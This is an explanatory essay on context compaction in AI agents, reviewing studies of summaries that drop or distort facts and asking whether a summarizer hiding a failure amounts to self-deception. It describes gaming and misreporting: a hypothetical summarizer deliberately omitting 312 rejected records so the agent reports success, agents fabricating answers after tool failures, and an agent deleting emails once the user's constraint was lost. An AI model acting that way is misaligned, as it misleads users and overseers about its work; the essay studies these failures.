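# When One Model Call Summarizes an Agent's History and Another Reports It: Self-Deception, Deception or Neither

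## What happens when an agent's history is replaced by a summary?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by calling a language model repeatedly. The program carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or querying a database, and feeds the results back to the model. Over a long task, the record of these steps outgrows what the model can take in at once, so most agent programs have the model summarize it and then continue from the summary, a process developers call compaction.

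If the summary leaves out an early failure, a later model call working from it may tell the user that everything went fine, with nothing in its context to suggest otherwise. Yet the call that wrote the summary had the failure in its context. Seen from outside, one system had the bad news and then sincerely denied it. That looks a lot like self-deception, which philosophers have long found puzzling in people. It also looks like one party deceiving another, and like information simply being lost in transmission.

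### How an agent calls a model

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns another. One run of that function is a model call, and its input is called the context. Every model has a hard limit on the length of the context, known as the context window. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the harness, the ordinary software around the model, copies the earlier output into the new input.

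The harness adds the user's message to the accumulated history, compacts the history if it no longer fits in the model's context window, and calls the model. If the response requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and starts another round. Otherwise, it shows the response to the user. Tirmazi and colleagues took this description from the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they report the same core design in Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and several others. A single user message can set off dozens of rounds, each of which adds file contents, command output or error messages to the history.

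Harnesses summarize an agent's history because the model can read only a limited amount at once. In practice the usable length is shorter than the official window, because the quality of a model's reasoning falls as its input grows. The harness could store the full record, and often does, so it could go back to that record and write a fresh summary for every question. For a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary, Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that this would cost $13 per query with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and that the summary alone would take about 26 minutes to write. So harnesses compact the history once, and later calls use that summary.

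### Trigger, prompt, summary, rebuilt context

Compaction normally begins when the token count crosses a threshold. In Inspect, the agent-testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, the default is 90 percent of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Anthropic's programming interface had a default trigger of 150,000 input tokens in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. Developers can also choose when to compact, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends that they do so wherever the option exists. The timing does not depend on whether the last few steps went well or badly in any of these arrangements.

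The harness then makes a model call, the summarizer, to write the summary. Its context holds the history and an instruction, and the wording of the instruction matters. In its default prompt of May 2026, Anthropic told the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." That list doesn't mention failures, though they could fit under "state" or "learnings." UK AISI describes its default prompt as a request for the task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 such prompts from the official repositories of widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. A summarizer following one of those 21 prompts has to work out where the task stands and where it should go, as well as shorten the history.

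Anthropic's default prompt also addresses the summarizer as the one who wrote the transcript, and explains that the summary is needed "so you can continue to make progress". Here "you" refers both to the call that writes the summary and to the call that will read it. This is the natural way to talk, and it shows how easy it is to describe the two calls as a single self. But the wording is an engineer's drafting choice, and it doesn't settle whether the two calls form one subject.

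Real summaries of this kind look like competent handover notes. Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, a worked example from Anthropic, has an agent process five customer support tickets with the threshold set very low on purpose, so that compaction happens twice. The first summary lists the two finished tickets, and it includes the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid. By the second summary the number has gone and only the phrase "tracking number reported invalid" remains. A note that the knowledge-base tool returns an error for the category "shipping" appears in both. So facts do drop out from one summary to the next, and reports of errors can also survive two rounds without trouble. (How often they do is a matter of measurement, and one demonstration with five tickets can't supply it.)

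Last, the harness replaces the old messages with the summary and calls the model again. The call that continues the work and eventually answers the user is the actor. In most systems, a developer can read the summary that the actor received. OpenAI's interface makes this harder because it returns an encrypted compaction item that is not meant for humans to read.

### Why an omission stays omitted

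Compaction repeats, and the repetition has a simple form. Min and Chen write it, in slightly different notation and before a pruning step of their own, as

$$M_t = C(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t)$$

Here *t* counts the compactions, starting at 1. *P* is the fixed prompt (the system instructions and the task statement). *M*<sub>t−1</sub> is the previous summary, which is empty when *t* = 1. *H*<sub>t</sub> is the history since the last compaction, and *R*<sub>t</sub> is the most recent interaction, which the harness keeps word for word. *C* is the summarizer, and *M*<sub>t</sub> is the new summary. The agent continues from *P*, *M*<sub>t</sub> and *R*<sub>t</sub>, and no longer has *H*<sub>t</sub>.

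Suppose a fact occurs only in *H*<sub>t</sub> and the summarizer leaves it out of *M*<sub>t</sub>. The next summary is *C*(*P*, *M*<sub>t</sub>, *H*<sub>t+1</sub>, *R*<sub>t+1</sub>). The fact isn't in *M*<sub>t</sub> or in *P*, which never changes, so unless the summarizer guesses it, something after the compaction has to bring it back through *H*<sub>t+1</sub> or *R*<sub>t+1</sub>. The agent might reread a log file or run the failed command again, or the user might complain. If nothing brings the fact back, the same argument applies at every later compaction.

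A fact that makes it into the first summary can still be lost in any later compaction. If each compaction had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the fact (an assumption for illustration), it would survive five compactions about 59 percent of the time. The risk is higher in designs that summarize the old summary again instead of copying it forward. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, an agent program whose summarizer Min and Chen study in detail, does this each time it summarizes new messages.

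The actor also gets no sign that anything is missing. A summary in ordinary prose doesn't mark its omissions, so a sentence that leaves out a failure reads just like a sentence about a step that had none. By contrast, when the old history is too long even for the summarizer, OpenClaw's harness gives the summarizer a sample of it and marks each gap with its size. If the failure falls in one of those gaps, the summarizer never had it in its context and so did not hide it.

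Tirmazi and colleagues model the summary as a message of limited length from a sender, which has the history, to a receiver. The receiver gets a question only after the message is fixed and has to answer it from the message alone. They prove that the smallest summary budget that achieves a given error rate on a set of questions equals a quantity already known in computer science, the one-way communication complexity of the corresponding problem (the length of the shortest single message with which one party can let another answer within that error rate). The order of events matters more here than the theorem, because the summarizer writes before anyone has asked the question and so has to predict what the user will want to know.

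### What survives

In practice, systems don't always preserve *P* and *R*<sub>t</sub> as the recurrence assumes. *P* is supposed to be permanent, and Min and Chen assume that it contains the task. In Navid's demonstration, however, the task was in the first user message, and the harness replaced that message along with all the others, leaving only the summarizer's paraphrase of the agent's instructions. Systems also differ in how they handle recent turns, *R*<sub>t</sub>. OpenClaw keeps them, with a default of about 20,000 tokens when a user compacts manually. Anthropic's interface keeps them word for word if the developer configures it to.

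Information in files survives compaction more reliably than information in the conversation. After compaction, Anthropic's Claude Code rereads up to five of the most recently modified files, although it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. It also reloads most of the material that loaded at startup. Inspect can warn the model shortly before compaction so that the model can save decisions and discoveries to memory files. If a call records a failure in one of these files, the actor can learn of it even if the summary omits it, provided that a later call opens the file.

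The transcript is the full record of steps before compaction. UK AISI states that in Inspect, compaction changes only what the model receives, and the agent program keeps every message. OpenClaw also stores older entries but does not send them to the summarizer again. In other systems the record may disappear. Anthropic stores no copy for a customer with a zero-retention contract, and the customer's own software may discard the old messages once the summary arrives. Even if a transcript exists, the actor may not be able to search it, and a transcript that no model call reads does not affect the answer the user gets.

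### An invented example

Suppose a company has an agent import 12,000 customer records into a new database and then build sales reports from them. At step 41 the database rejects 312 of the records. The agent retries, fails again, and moves on to the reports. At step 60 the context reaches its threshold and the harness calls the summarizer. The summary's only sentence about the import is "The customer import was run." At step 75 the user asks whether all the records are in, and the actor answers that they are.

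The rejection is in *H*<sub>1</sub> but not in *M*<sub>1</sub>, and nothing between steps 60 and 75 reintroduces it. The database holds 11,688 of the records, so the report is false. It is also sincere, in the sense that it matches what the actor represents as true given its context. The summary sentence is true, because the import *was* run. The actor itself inferred "complete" from "run". A more careful actor would have counted the rows and found the shortfall.

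It's unclear from the story why the summarizer left out the rejection, and the verdict may depend on the reason. It helps to distinguish three versions of the story.

In the *space variant*, the summarizer had to fit hundreds of details into a page or two, and it left this one out for lack of space. Including it would have taken only a dozen words, but so would including most of the others. The summarizer didn't omit it because it was a failure, and could have omitted a successful import with an odd file name for the same reason of space.

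In the *tilt variant*, the omission results from training. Suppose the developers rewarded runs that ended with satisfied users, and runs whose summaries left out failures tended to end that way. Training would then have made the model less likely to include failures in its summaries than other equally important facts. The summarizer's written reasoning at step 60 doesn't mention hiding anything, but the omission is part of a pattern that would show up when comparing many summaries.

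In the *deliberate variant*, the evidence comes from a single run. Many models write out reasoning before their answer, and here the summarizer writes that the 312 rejected records would make the work look unfinished, and that it is better to leave them out so that the next stage reports success. The summarizer then writes the same sentence as in the other two variants.

All three variants deliberately use the same sentence. The actor at step 75 gets an identical context in each, and its answer is equally sincere. If one variant is deception and another is an accident, the difference must lie in the summarizer or its training rather than in the actor.

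Two variations in setup can occur with any of these causes. In the *two-model setup*, the summarizer runs on a different model from the actor. Inspect uses the agent's own model for the summary by default, and Min and Chen call a shared model the standard design, but UK AISI's sample code uses a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. If "self" in "self-deception" refers to the model, this setup should matter a great deal. In the *searchable setup*, the transcript stays on disk and the actor has a tool for searching it. The actor could then find the rejection at step 41 with one query, but it answers without searching.

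### Deception, self-deception and two paradoxes

Whether "deception" is the right word depends on what the summarizer and the actor are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out the traditional model. In deception between people, A intentionally gets B to believe something that A knows, or truly believes, is false. In self-deception, one person plays both roles. The model is attractive because it separates self-deception from plain error, since the self-deceiver brings about the false belief on purpose. But it leads to two paradoxes. The static paradox is about the resulting state of mind. As deceiver, the person believes that the claim is false, and as deceived, she believes that it is true, but it seems impossible to hold both beliefs consciously at the same time. The dynamic (or strategic) paradox is about the process. She has to be aware of her plan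 to carry it out, but a trick she is aware of won't fool her. Philosophers who want to keep the traditional model mostly divide the person, either into earlier and later stages or into parts of one mind. Others drop the requirement that self-deception be intentional, that it involve contradictory beliefs, or both.

Compaction seems to avoid both paradoxes easily. No single call has to represent the import as both failed and complete, and the actor can be deceived by the summary because it has no access to what went into writing it. But compaction may avoid the paradoxes by dividing the subject so thoroughly that no self is left to be deceived. There are then three possible verdicts on the false report at step 75.

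If this is self-deception, the agent is one subject from step 41 to step 75 that knew the truth, arranged to lose it and ended up sincerely asserting the opposite. If it is deception, the summarizer misled the actor, which passed the falsehood on to the user. This reading doesn't require a unified self, but on the traditional model it does require that the summarizer believed the import fell short and intended the actor to believe otherwise. The third possibility is that information was lost. The summarizer had limited space and left something out, and the actor filled the gap with the most likely guess. On this reading, a full description of the event would mention token budgets and training data but not anyone's beliefs or intentions.

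## What do summaries leave out or get wrong?

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) documents how false results can get into the summaries of Anthropic's Claude Code. A long-running command prints lines to the terminal as it works, but the system kills it for exceeding its time limit before it has saved its results. The command returns exit code 143, but the summarizer doesn't treat this as a reason to doubt the output and records the printed lines as confirmed results. Later sessions then build on them without checking.

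An article on Daniel Vaughan's Codex website (2026) retells the report in more detail. In its example, the summarizer listed two iterations of a job as successful, but the output file contained eleven server error responses and no successful entries. A false confirmation also passed from a summary written by Claude Opus 4.7 to a later session in which Claude Opus 4.6 relied on it.

Tamba describes four instances from one 48-hour workflow and makes no claim about rates. The instances show that the error happens in a real product, and the steps from terminal to false report are easy to follow. Estimating how often it happens would require counting all the killed commands in many workflows, including those that Claude Code summarized correctly.

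"Fabricate", the word Tamba's subtitle uses for what the tools did, isn't quite right, because the lines did appear in the terminal. The summarizer turned a partial result into a finished one, which I call an *upgrade*. An *omission* leaves a fact from the history out of the summary, and an *invention* is an entry that nothing in the history supports. The line between omission and upgrade is thin, because dropping "and then timed out" from "the script printed two results and then timed out" makes the partial result read like a finished one.

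The upgrade in the Claude Code cases may also have happened without any call representing the job as unfinished. If the summarizer accepted the printed lines as true, there was no deceiver on the traditional model. The invented import is different because the agent received an explicit message that the database had rejected 312 records.

### Entries that nothing supports

Min and Chen looked for unsupported entries on a larger scale. They also surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that 23 included instructions to record observed state and results. The survey has no separate category for failures. They then tested OpenClaw's summarizer, which has to fill in five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints, pending user requests and exact identifiers. A failed step could go under some of these, but none is specifically for failures.

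Min and Chen ran this summarizer on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents run errands such as sending messages or refunding payments. They ran each task three times, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and summarizer, and collected 667 summaries. A separate model estimated the probability that each entry's content came from the environment's output or the previous summary. They counted an entry as unsupported if the estimate was below 0.5.

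| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

These shares are upper bounds, because the judge tends to miss support that exists. Min and Chen also found that unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6 percent against 92.2 percent). The high figure for pending requests overstates the problem, because the user's own instruction didn't count as a source.

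Still, some of these entries led agents to make mistakes. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that had gone wrong, and in 29 of them the agent was acting on a specific summary entry. The environment's outputs supported 4 of those entries, contradicted 3, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

In 15 of the 29 runs, the summarizer changed the task's meaning when restating it. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summarizer wrote a to-do to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In 5 runs, the summarizer added a result to report that the task didn't call for. In 3, it wrote something that the environment's output contradicted, such as a wrong total for one roommate's payments, which the agent then included in its final sum. In the last 6, it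 either carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. Upgrades of the kind Tamba describes therefore account for at most 6 of the 29 runs.

The 29 runs are not all independent. Nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task and had the same error. Counting each combination of task and error once leaves 15 of 19 cases. Language models did the tracing, following a written protocol. Min and Chen set the context window at only 4,096 tokens so that short tasks would need compaction.

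An agent can also follow an entry that didn't cause the failure, and replay tests can check for this. Min and Chen do have some evidence that unsupported entries cause failures. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, deleting those entries raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs from 64.3 to 73.2 percent. Without any compaction, the share was 78.6 percent.

### Facts that drop out

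Other researchers found mostly omissions. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly 90 percent of the compaction failures in their coding and web-search runs to omission, and the rest to unsupported content or a mixture of both. One agent had three candidate answers to a question and had partly verified one of them, Tom. The summarizer listed only the other two as awaiting verification, and the agent never went back to Tom, who was the right answer.

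The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count differently. Min and Chen asked whether the failing action carried out something in the summary, which doesn't identify omissions. By their count, the movie list is a case of following an entry, even though the error was that the summarizer dropped the words "as per their request". An omitted qualifier can therefore count as a missing fact in one study and a misleading entry in the other.

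Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how such errors affect an agent's later work. They took 200 tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three trial runs and stopped a successful run of each task partway. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent continued from the summary, with no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. On average it finished 56.7 percent of the tasks, and 68.5 percent with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. Tenfold compression and a tight limit on actions make this a hard test, so summaries may well do less harm in ordinary sessions.

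When summarizers left out information or progress, agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions. An agent was more likely to stop early if the summarizer had presented tentative evidence as settled. Early stopping is closer to the false step-75 report of the invented import, since an agent that takes a matter as settled has no reason to check it.

The damage also depended on whether the agent could still find the lost information elsewhere. On web-search tasks, accuracy was 52.9 percent when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 34.6 percent when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, accuracy rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent between the same two points. An agent's code stays in the repository after compaction, while search findings mostly exist only in the context. Even with no summary, the coding agent finished 71.9 percent of the tasks from the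 three-quarter point by working from the files in the repository.

### The user's conditions

A user's instructions about how to do a task often exist only in the conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to them when the conversation is compacted. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they said so. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message to continue that didn't authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

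The summarizer kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8 percent). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message, so they aren't a hundred independent trials, but the direction of the difference is clear enough. In one session that Wang and colleagues print, the summarizer dropped the constraint and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent was then following the instructions in its context.

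For a more systematic test, which they call ConPACT, Wang and colleagues planted constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens and measured two things after compaction. For *retention*, a judging model decided whether the meaning of the constraint was still present in the summary. For *compliance*, a model continuing from the summary answered a question with two options, one of which respected the constraint. Since a model might pick that option anyway, they corrected for the baseline:

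$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{upper}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

*ER* is effective retention. *c*<sub>comp</sub> is the compliance rate after compaction, *c*<sub>none</sub> is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and *c*<sub>upper</sub> is the rate when the constraint appears right after the summary. If the three rates were 50, 40 and 90 percent, *ER* would be 0.2, so compaction would have removed four fifths of the constraint's effect.

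The compaction methods retained 17 percent of the planted constraints on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, retained 98 percent in its best setting and 6.7 percent in its worst. Two methods that cut text without writing a summary retained none. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90 percent on one of the datasets.

Some of the loss may come from the way Wang and colleagues built the histories. For the chat dataset, they joined about 128 separate conversations end to end and usually put the constraint in the first message. A summarizer could reasonably treat that constraint as outdated, although it was worded to apply to the rest of the session. But retention was also low when the constraint wasn't planted. In 126 cases where it was already part of a real coding task, no method retained more than 28.6 percent.

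### When the full record stays on disk

Such losses can have little effect on test scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models long tasks, such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch, and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

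The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that, on average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summarizers dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In line with the coding results above, Salle and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the agent can recover most of what the summary lacks by rereading its own files, but can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

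One of their conditions resembles the searchable setup. Before each compaction, the harness saved the full history to a file, and the summary stated where to find it. This didn't improve the scores. On the paper-replication task, the two newer models stayed near their usual results, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test covered only three papers with two runs each, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also measured task success rather than the accuracy of answers about an early failure. Even so, a saved transcript alone doesn't seem to undo the effects of compaction.

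When a summary omits an agent's failures, some can still be discovered without the transcript. A row count, for example, would reveal the 312 rejected records. But if the agent skipped a check or abandoned a method, the transcript may contain the only evidence.

### How models report a failed tool

A gap in a summary leads to a false report only if the actor fills it with good news. Two studies of tool failures suggest when models do that, although both put the fault in a tool's output rather than in a summary.

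In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for exact values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and then made the tool return nothing usable. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined for a made-up reason such as a policy. On the 688 questions in their main analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, responded dishonestly 14.1 percent of the time.

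The rate of responses labeled "dishonest" depended largely on whether the tool reported the failure. When the tool returned an error status, the rate was 0.0 percent. When it returned a status of "ok" without a usable value, the rate ranged from 3.5 percent when the output was visibly cut off to 45.3 percent when a redaction mark replaced the value. The label describes outputs and implies nothing about intent. It also covers responses that give the unusable content as the answer, so some of the 45.3 percent may be sentences that give the balance as "redacted", which would mislead very few readers.

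Sethi and colleagues then required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded. With that one extra sentence in the prompt, the dishonest rate fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. They also examined nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used longer tasks with real files and databases, and the agent usually had another way to get the answer. Across 2,100 runs with an injected fault, four models recovered in 45.6 percent, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1 percent, and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3 percent. The rate of wrong or unsupported answers ranged from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the four.

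Agents gave false answers most often, in 38.3 percent of runs, when a fault returned only part of the data. One agent read half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", but the true figure was $48,750. When the system denied permission to a file, agents failed and said so in 78.1 percent of runs. They still gave false answers in 15.3 percent, so a declared failure doesn't guarantee an honest report on a longer task. Sethi and colleagues' near-perfect result for declared failures may hold only when the model has nothing left to do but answer.

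Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts the damaged data when it first receives it and builds on it, usually without retrying. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. This is a correlation, and it may arise because agents that notice a problem are the ones that retry.

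If these results carry over to summaries, the most important factor is whether the summarizer reports the failure as a failure. An actor that reads "The database rejected 312 records" is in much the same position as a model that has received an error status, whereas "The customer import was run" looks like success and omits the fact the actor needs. Nobody seems to have compared these two kinds of summary directly.

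Because of silent ingestion, the error can also predate the summary. If the agent has already mistaken half a table for the whole table, a summarizer that accurately records the agent's conclusion passes on a falsehood, and no model call in the chain has represented the truth. A false report after compaction is therefore weak evidence that any part of the system represented the truth. Checking this requires finding where the failure last appeared in the transcript.

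### The agent's own failures

None of these studies measures how often summarizers drop the agent's own failures compared with other events of similar importance, and no published study appears to have done so. *Compaction Traps* (2026), a blog post about long-running agents, describes agents that repeatedly call a failing tool because no record of the earlier error remains in their context. But this anecdote doesn't show that summarizers are more likely to drop failures than successes. It is less clear whether any developer's system card for a model discusses reports made after compaction.

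The comparison wouldn't be hard to set up. A researcher could take pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether one step succeeded or failed, have the same model summarize both, and count how often the summaries mention the step. They might mention failures less often than successes because prompts ask for progress and next steps, or more often because the next step depends on knowing about them. The summary in Navid's demonstration did keep the tool error. Summarizers also lose users' instructions and correct answers, so a missing failure isn't by itself a sign that the model avoids bad news.

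## Do the two calls fit the divided mind that philosophers proposed?

In the deliberate variant of the import story, the summarizer hides the rejected records and the actor then reports a complete import in good faith. Here the two calls look like the halves of a divided mind. Philosophers proposed such minds mainly to resolve the two paradoxes of self-deception, since each part can hold one of the two beliefs and the deceived part can't see what the deceiving part is doing.

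Marraffa (2012), in *Remnants of Psychoanalysis*, finds the same idea in the late nineteenth century. Neurologists and psychiatrists were then describing patients with hysteria and multiple personality who did things that seemed to come from a mind but lay outside their awareness. One response, which William James stated in 1890, was that a person's consciousness can split into parts that coexist but ignore one another. Modern accounts of self-deception revive this response and differ mostly in how much of a person they put on each side of the split.

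### From a censor to a wall

Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, trace the strongest accounts of the divided mind back to Sigmund Freud. In Freud's early theory, a censor blocks unconscious wishes that would disturb the person if they became conscious, and the person doesn't know this is happening. The censor has to be selective, stopping threatening thoughts but letting harmless ones through.

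Among later philosophers, Amélie Rorty divided the person most thoroughly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she saw the deceiving part as a fairly independent agent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. She thought that people exaggerate how unified they are, and that each person is really "a multitude". John King-Farlow had earlier compared a person to a loose committee whose members question, warn and deceive each other, and whose chair rotates irregularly.

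David Pears's account needs only two parties, a main system and a sub-system. In the passages that Marraffa quotes, the sub-system forms around the wish for the irrational belief and is "organized like a person". It acts on the main system for the main system's comfort. Jon Elster objected that such a sub-system would need to have opinions about the main system and choose among ways of pleasing it, and that anything able to do this must have some kind of consciousness.

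In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson (1982) proposed the mildest division. He wanted only a boundary between conflicting attitudes and denied that there has to be a little agent on either side. The parts overlap, so one belief can belong to both. In a later essay, *Who is Fooled?*, he described the result as "a single mind not wholly integrated". Some readers still place him with Freud. Van Leeuwen's (2013) encyclopedia entry *Self-Deception*, for example, counts him as a champion of the view that one part of the mind deceives another. Davidson's wording fits the milder reading better, and this report uses that reading.

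### Why Davidson thought the mind had to be divided

Davidson's argument starts from the ordinary way of explaining what people do. A man exercises because he wants to be healthy and believes that exercise will make him so. The desire and the belief cause the action, and they are also reasons for it because they make sense of it.

In irrational cases, a mental cause is not a reason for what it causes. Davidson imagines a young man whose wish for shapely calves causes him to believe he has them. The wish is not evidence that he has them, so it is not a reason for the belief. Davidson finds the same structure in weakness of will, where someone acts against his own judgment of what would be best.

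Neither of the available ways of describing a wish easily explains how it could produce an irrational belief. If the wish is just a brain event that causes the belief, then the belief is the product of a blind force, which makes it *non*-rational rather than irrational. If the wish counts as a wish, with a content, then we would normally explain the belief by finding a reason for it, and there isn't one.

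Between two people, however, mental causes that aren't reasons are ordinary. In Davidson's example, a gardener who wants his neighbor to come into his garden grows a beautiful flower there. The neighbor longs to see the flower and walks in. The gardener's wish caused the longing and the visit, but it wasn't the neighbor's reason for either, and the neighbor may not have known about it. Neither person is irrational, because the cause is in one mind and the effect in another.

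Davidson concludes that if one attitude can cause another without giving a reason for it inside one person, as it can between two people, the mind must have separate parts. The boundary between them lies wherever this kind of causation occurs. Each part has to be more consistent than the whole, or the comparison with two people would lose its point.

Heil rejects that conclusion. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses his example of a person who insults someone against his own better judgment. On Heil's view, the desire to insult is stronger than its place in the person's ranking of reasons, and it wins without a divided mind. The paper sides with Davidson, whose dilemma suggests a reply, since a desire that wins by strength alone looks like a blind force again. That reply isn't decisive, because the person still acts against his own judgment, and perhaps that is all the irrationality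 there is. If Heil is right, we learn little about whether an agent deceives itself by finding a division inside it.

Davidson also warns that a mental cause that isn't a reason for its effect doesn't always involve irrationality. For example, someone who remembers a name by humming a tune isn't being irrational, even though the tune causes the memory without being a reason for it.

### What self-deception adds

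In *Deception and Division* (1986), Davidson turns from irrationality in general to self-deception. His example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has a discouraging instructor. Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he is aware that the evidence as a whole points to a third failure. Because this thought is painful, he tries to make himself expect to pass by dwelling on the good signs and pushing the bad ones into the background.

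Let *p* be the unwelcome claim. For Carlos, *p* is "I will fail the test". Davidson holds that a person is self-deceived about *p* under these conditions:

- The person has evidence that leads them to believe that *p* is more likely true than false.
- That belief, or the thought that they ought to hold it, moves them to do something with the intention of coming to believe not-*p*.
- The motivating state and the new belief exist together. In the strongest case, the belief that *p* keeps the belief that not-*p* going.

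The last condition brings back the static paradox. Davidson's answer is that a person can believe *p* and also believe not-*p*, but nobody can believe the single obvious contradiction "*p* and not-*p*". The two beliefs can coexist only as long as the person doesn't put them together, and the boundary keeps them apart. The requirement of total evidence is also on the far side of the boundary. Carlos normally follows this rule, which is to believe whatever all of one's available evidence best supports.

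### The import, condition by condition

In the invented import example, *p* is "some of the records are not in the database". Davidson would ascribe beliefs only to something with a large and mostly consistent set of them. For this test, we assume that a model call has such a set while it runs, and we use the deliberate variant because it is the most likely to count as self-deception.

The two beliefs do not exist at the same time. At step 60 the summarizer represents *p* as true, and its call ends when it has written the summary. By step 75, when the actor represents *p* as false, no running call represents the rejection. Most harnesses could hardly work otherwise, because the actor needs the finished summary before it can start. If the two calls formed King-Farlow's committee, its members would never be present at the same time.

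The searchable setup is harder because the transcript still exists at step 75 with the rejection in it, so one might say that the agent still believes *p*, as people believe many things they aren't thinking about. But a person's dormant beliefs affect what she does without her having to look them up, whereas the transcript has no effect on the actor until a call searches it. The 11,688 rows in the database also settle whether *p* is true, and nobody would call them a belief. Someone who counts a diary as part of its owner's memory may disagree, but even then, a transcript entry that no call reads can't be what keeps the actor confident.

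If both calls use the same model, they share its trained parameters. Those parameters contain nothing about this import, but in the tilt variant they contain a tendency to pass over failures. That tendency could also operate in the actor, and may even have helped it read "run" as "complete". So something like a motive can persist through compaction when the knowledge doesn't, but Davidson's self-deceiver needs both at the same time.

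The two calls match Davidson's picture most closely in sharing most of their beliefs. He illustrates the overlap with Ronald Reagan, who on one account knew that he had approved an exchange of arms for hostages and also believed that he hadn't. Reagan's two "minds" would have agreed about nearly everything else. Without a shared background, the two beliefs wouldn't be about the same deal. The summarizer and the actor likewise share a task, a set of tools, a language and, in the standard design, a model, but only one of them has the rejection.

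This match is weak evidence for a single mind, however, because any two colleagues on a project would also match in this way. Davidson remarks that all rational creatures share a general and mostly correct picture of the world. A small model that summarizes for a large one would still match the large one on what a database is. Overlap allows two parties to contradict each other, but it doesn't settle whether they are parts of one subject.

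**Does the true belief keep the false one going?** In the deliberate variant, the summarizer omits the rejection because it is bad news, so its representation of *p* at least helps to produce the actor's belief that not-*p*. In the space variant, the summarizer's representation of *p* doesn't help to produce that belief.

After step 60, though, the actor's belief needs no upkeep. Carlos has to maintain his belief because reality and memory keep threatening it, and Davidson thinks he does so because he is still aware of the evidence. Davidson makes this point against Pears, who had suggested that the self-deceiver forgets or hides how he came by his belief. Davidson agrees that self-deceivers would like to do this and that some succeed. But someone who succeeds ends up in "a pleasantly consistent frame of mind", and it's unclear that he is irrational at any moment. The actor at step 75 is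 in the same position.

A researcher could test for upkeep by adding the database's rejection message to the actor's context after it has reported a complete import, then asking again as the user. If the actor corrects itself at once, it had held the belief because of what it had been given. If it acknowledges the message in its written reasoning and then explains it away, it is behaving like Carlos. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that a correction is more likely, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers when a tool openly reported an error. But that model hadn't already committed itself to an answer, which might make a difference.

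The two calls are separated by a barrier more literal than any that philosophers proposed. Davidson infers the boundaries in a divided mind from conflicts between a person's beliefs. He says that introspection doesn't reveal these boundaries and that they help us describe irrational people coherently. A developer can find the barrier in an agent by reading the harness's code and the list of messages that the actor received. If the rejection isn't on that list, the actor can't have been even dimly aware of it.

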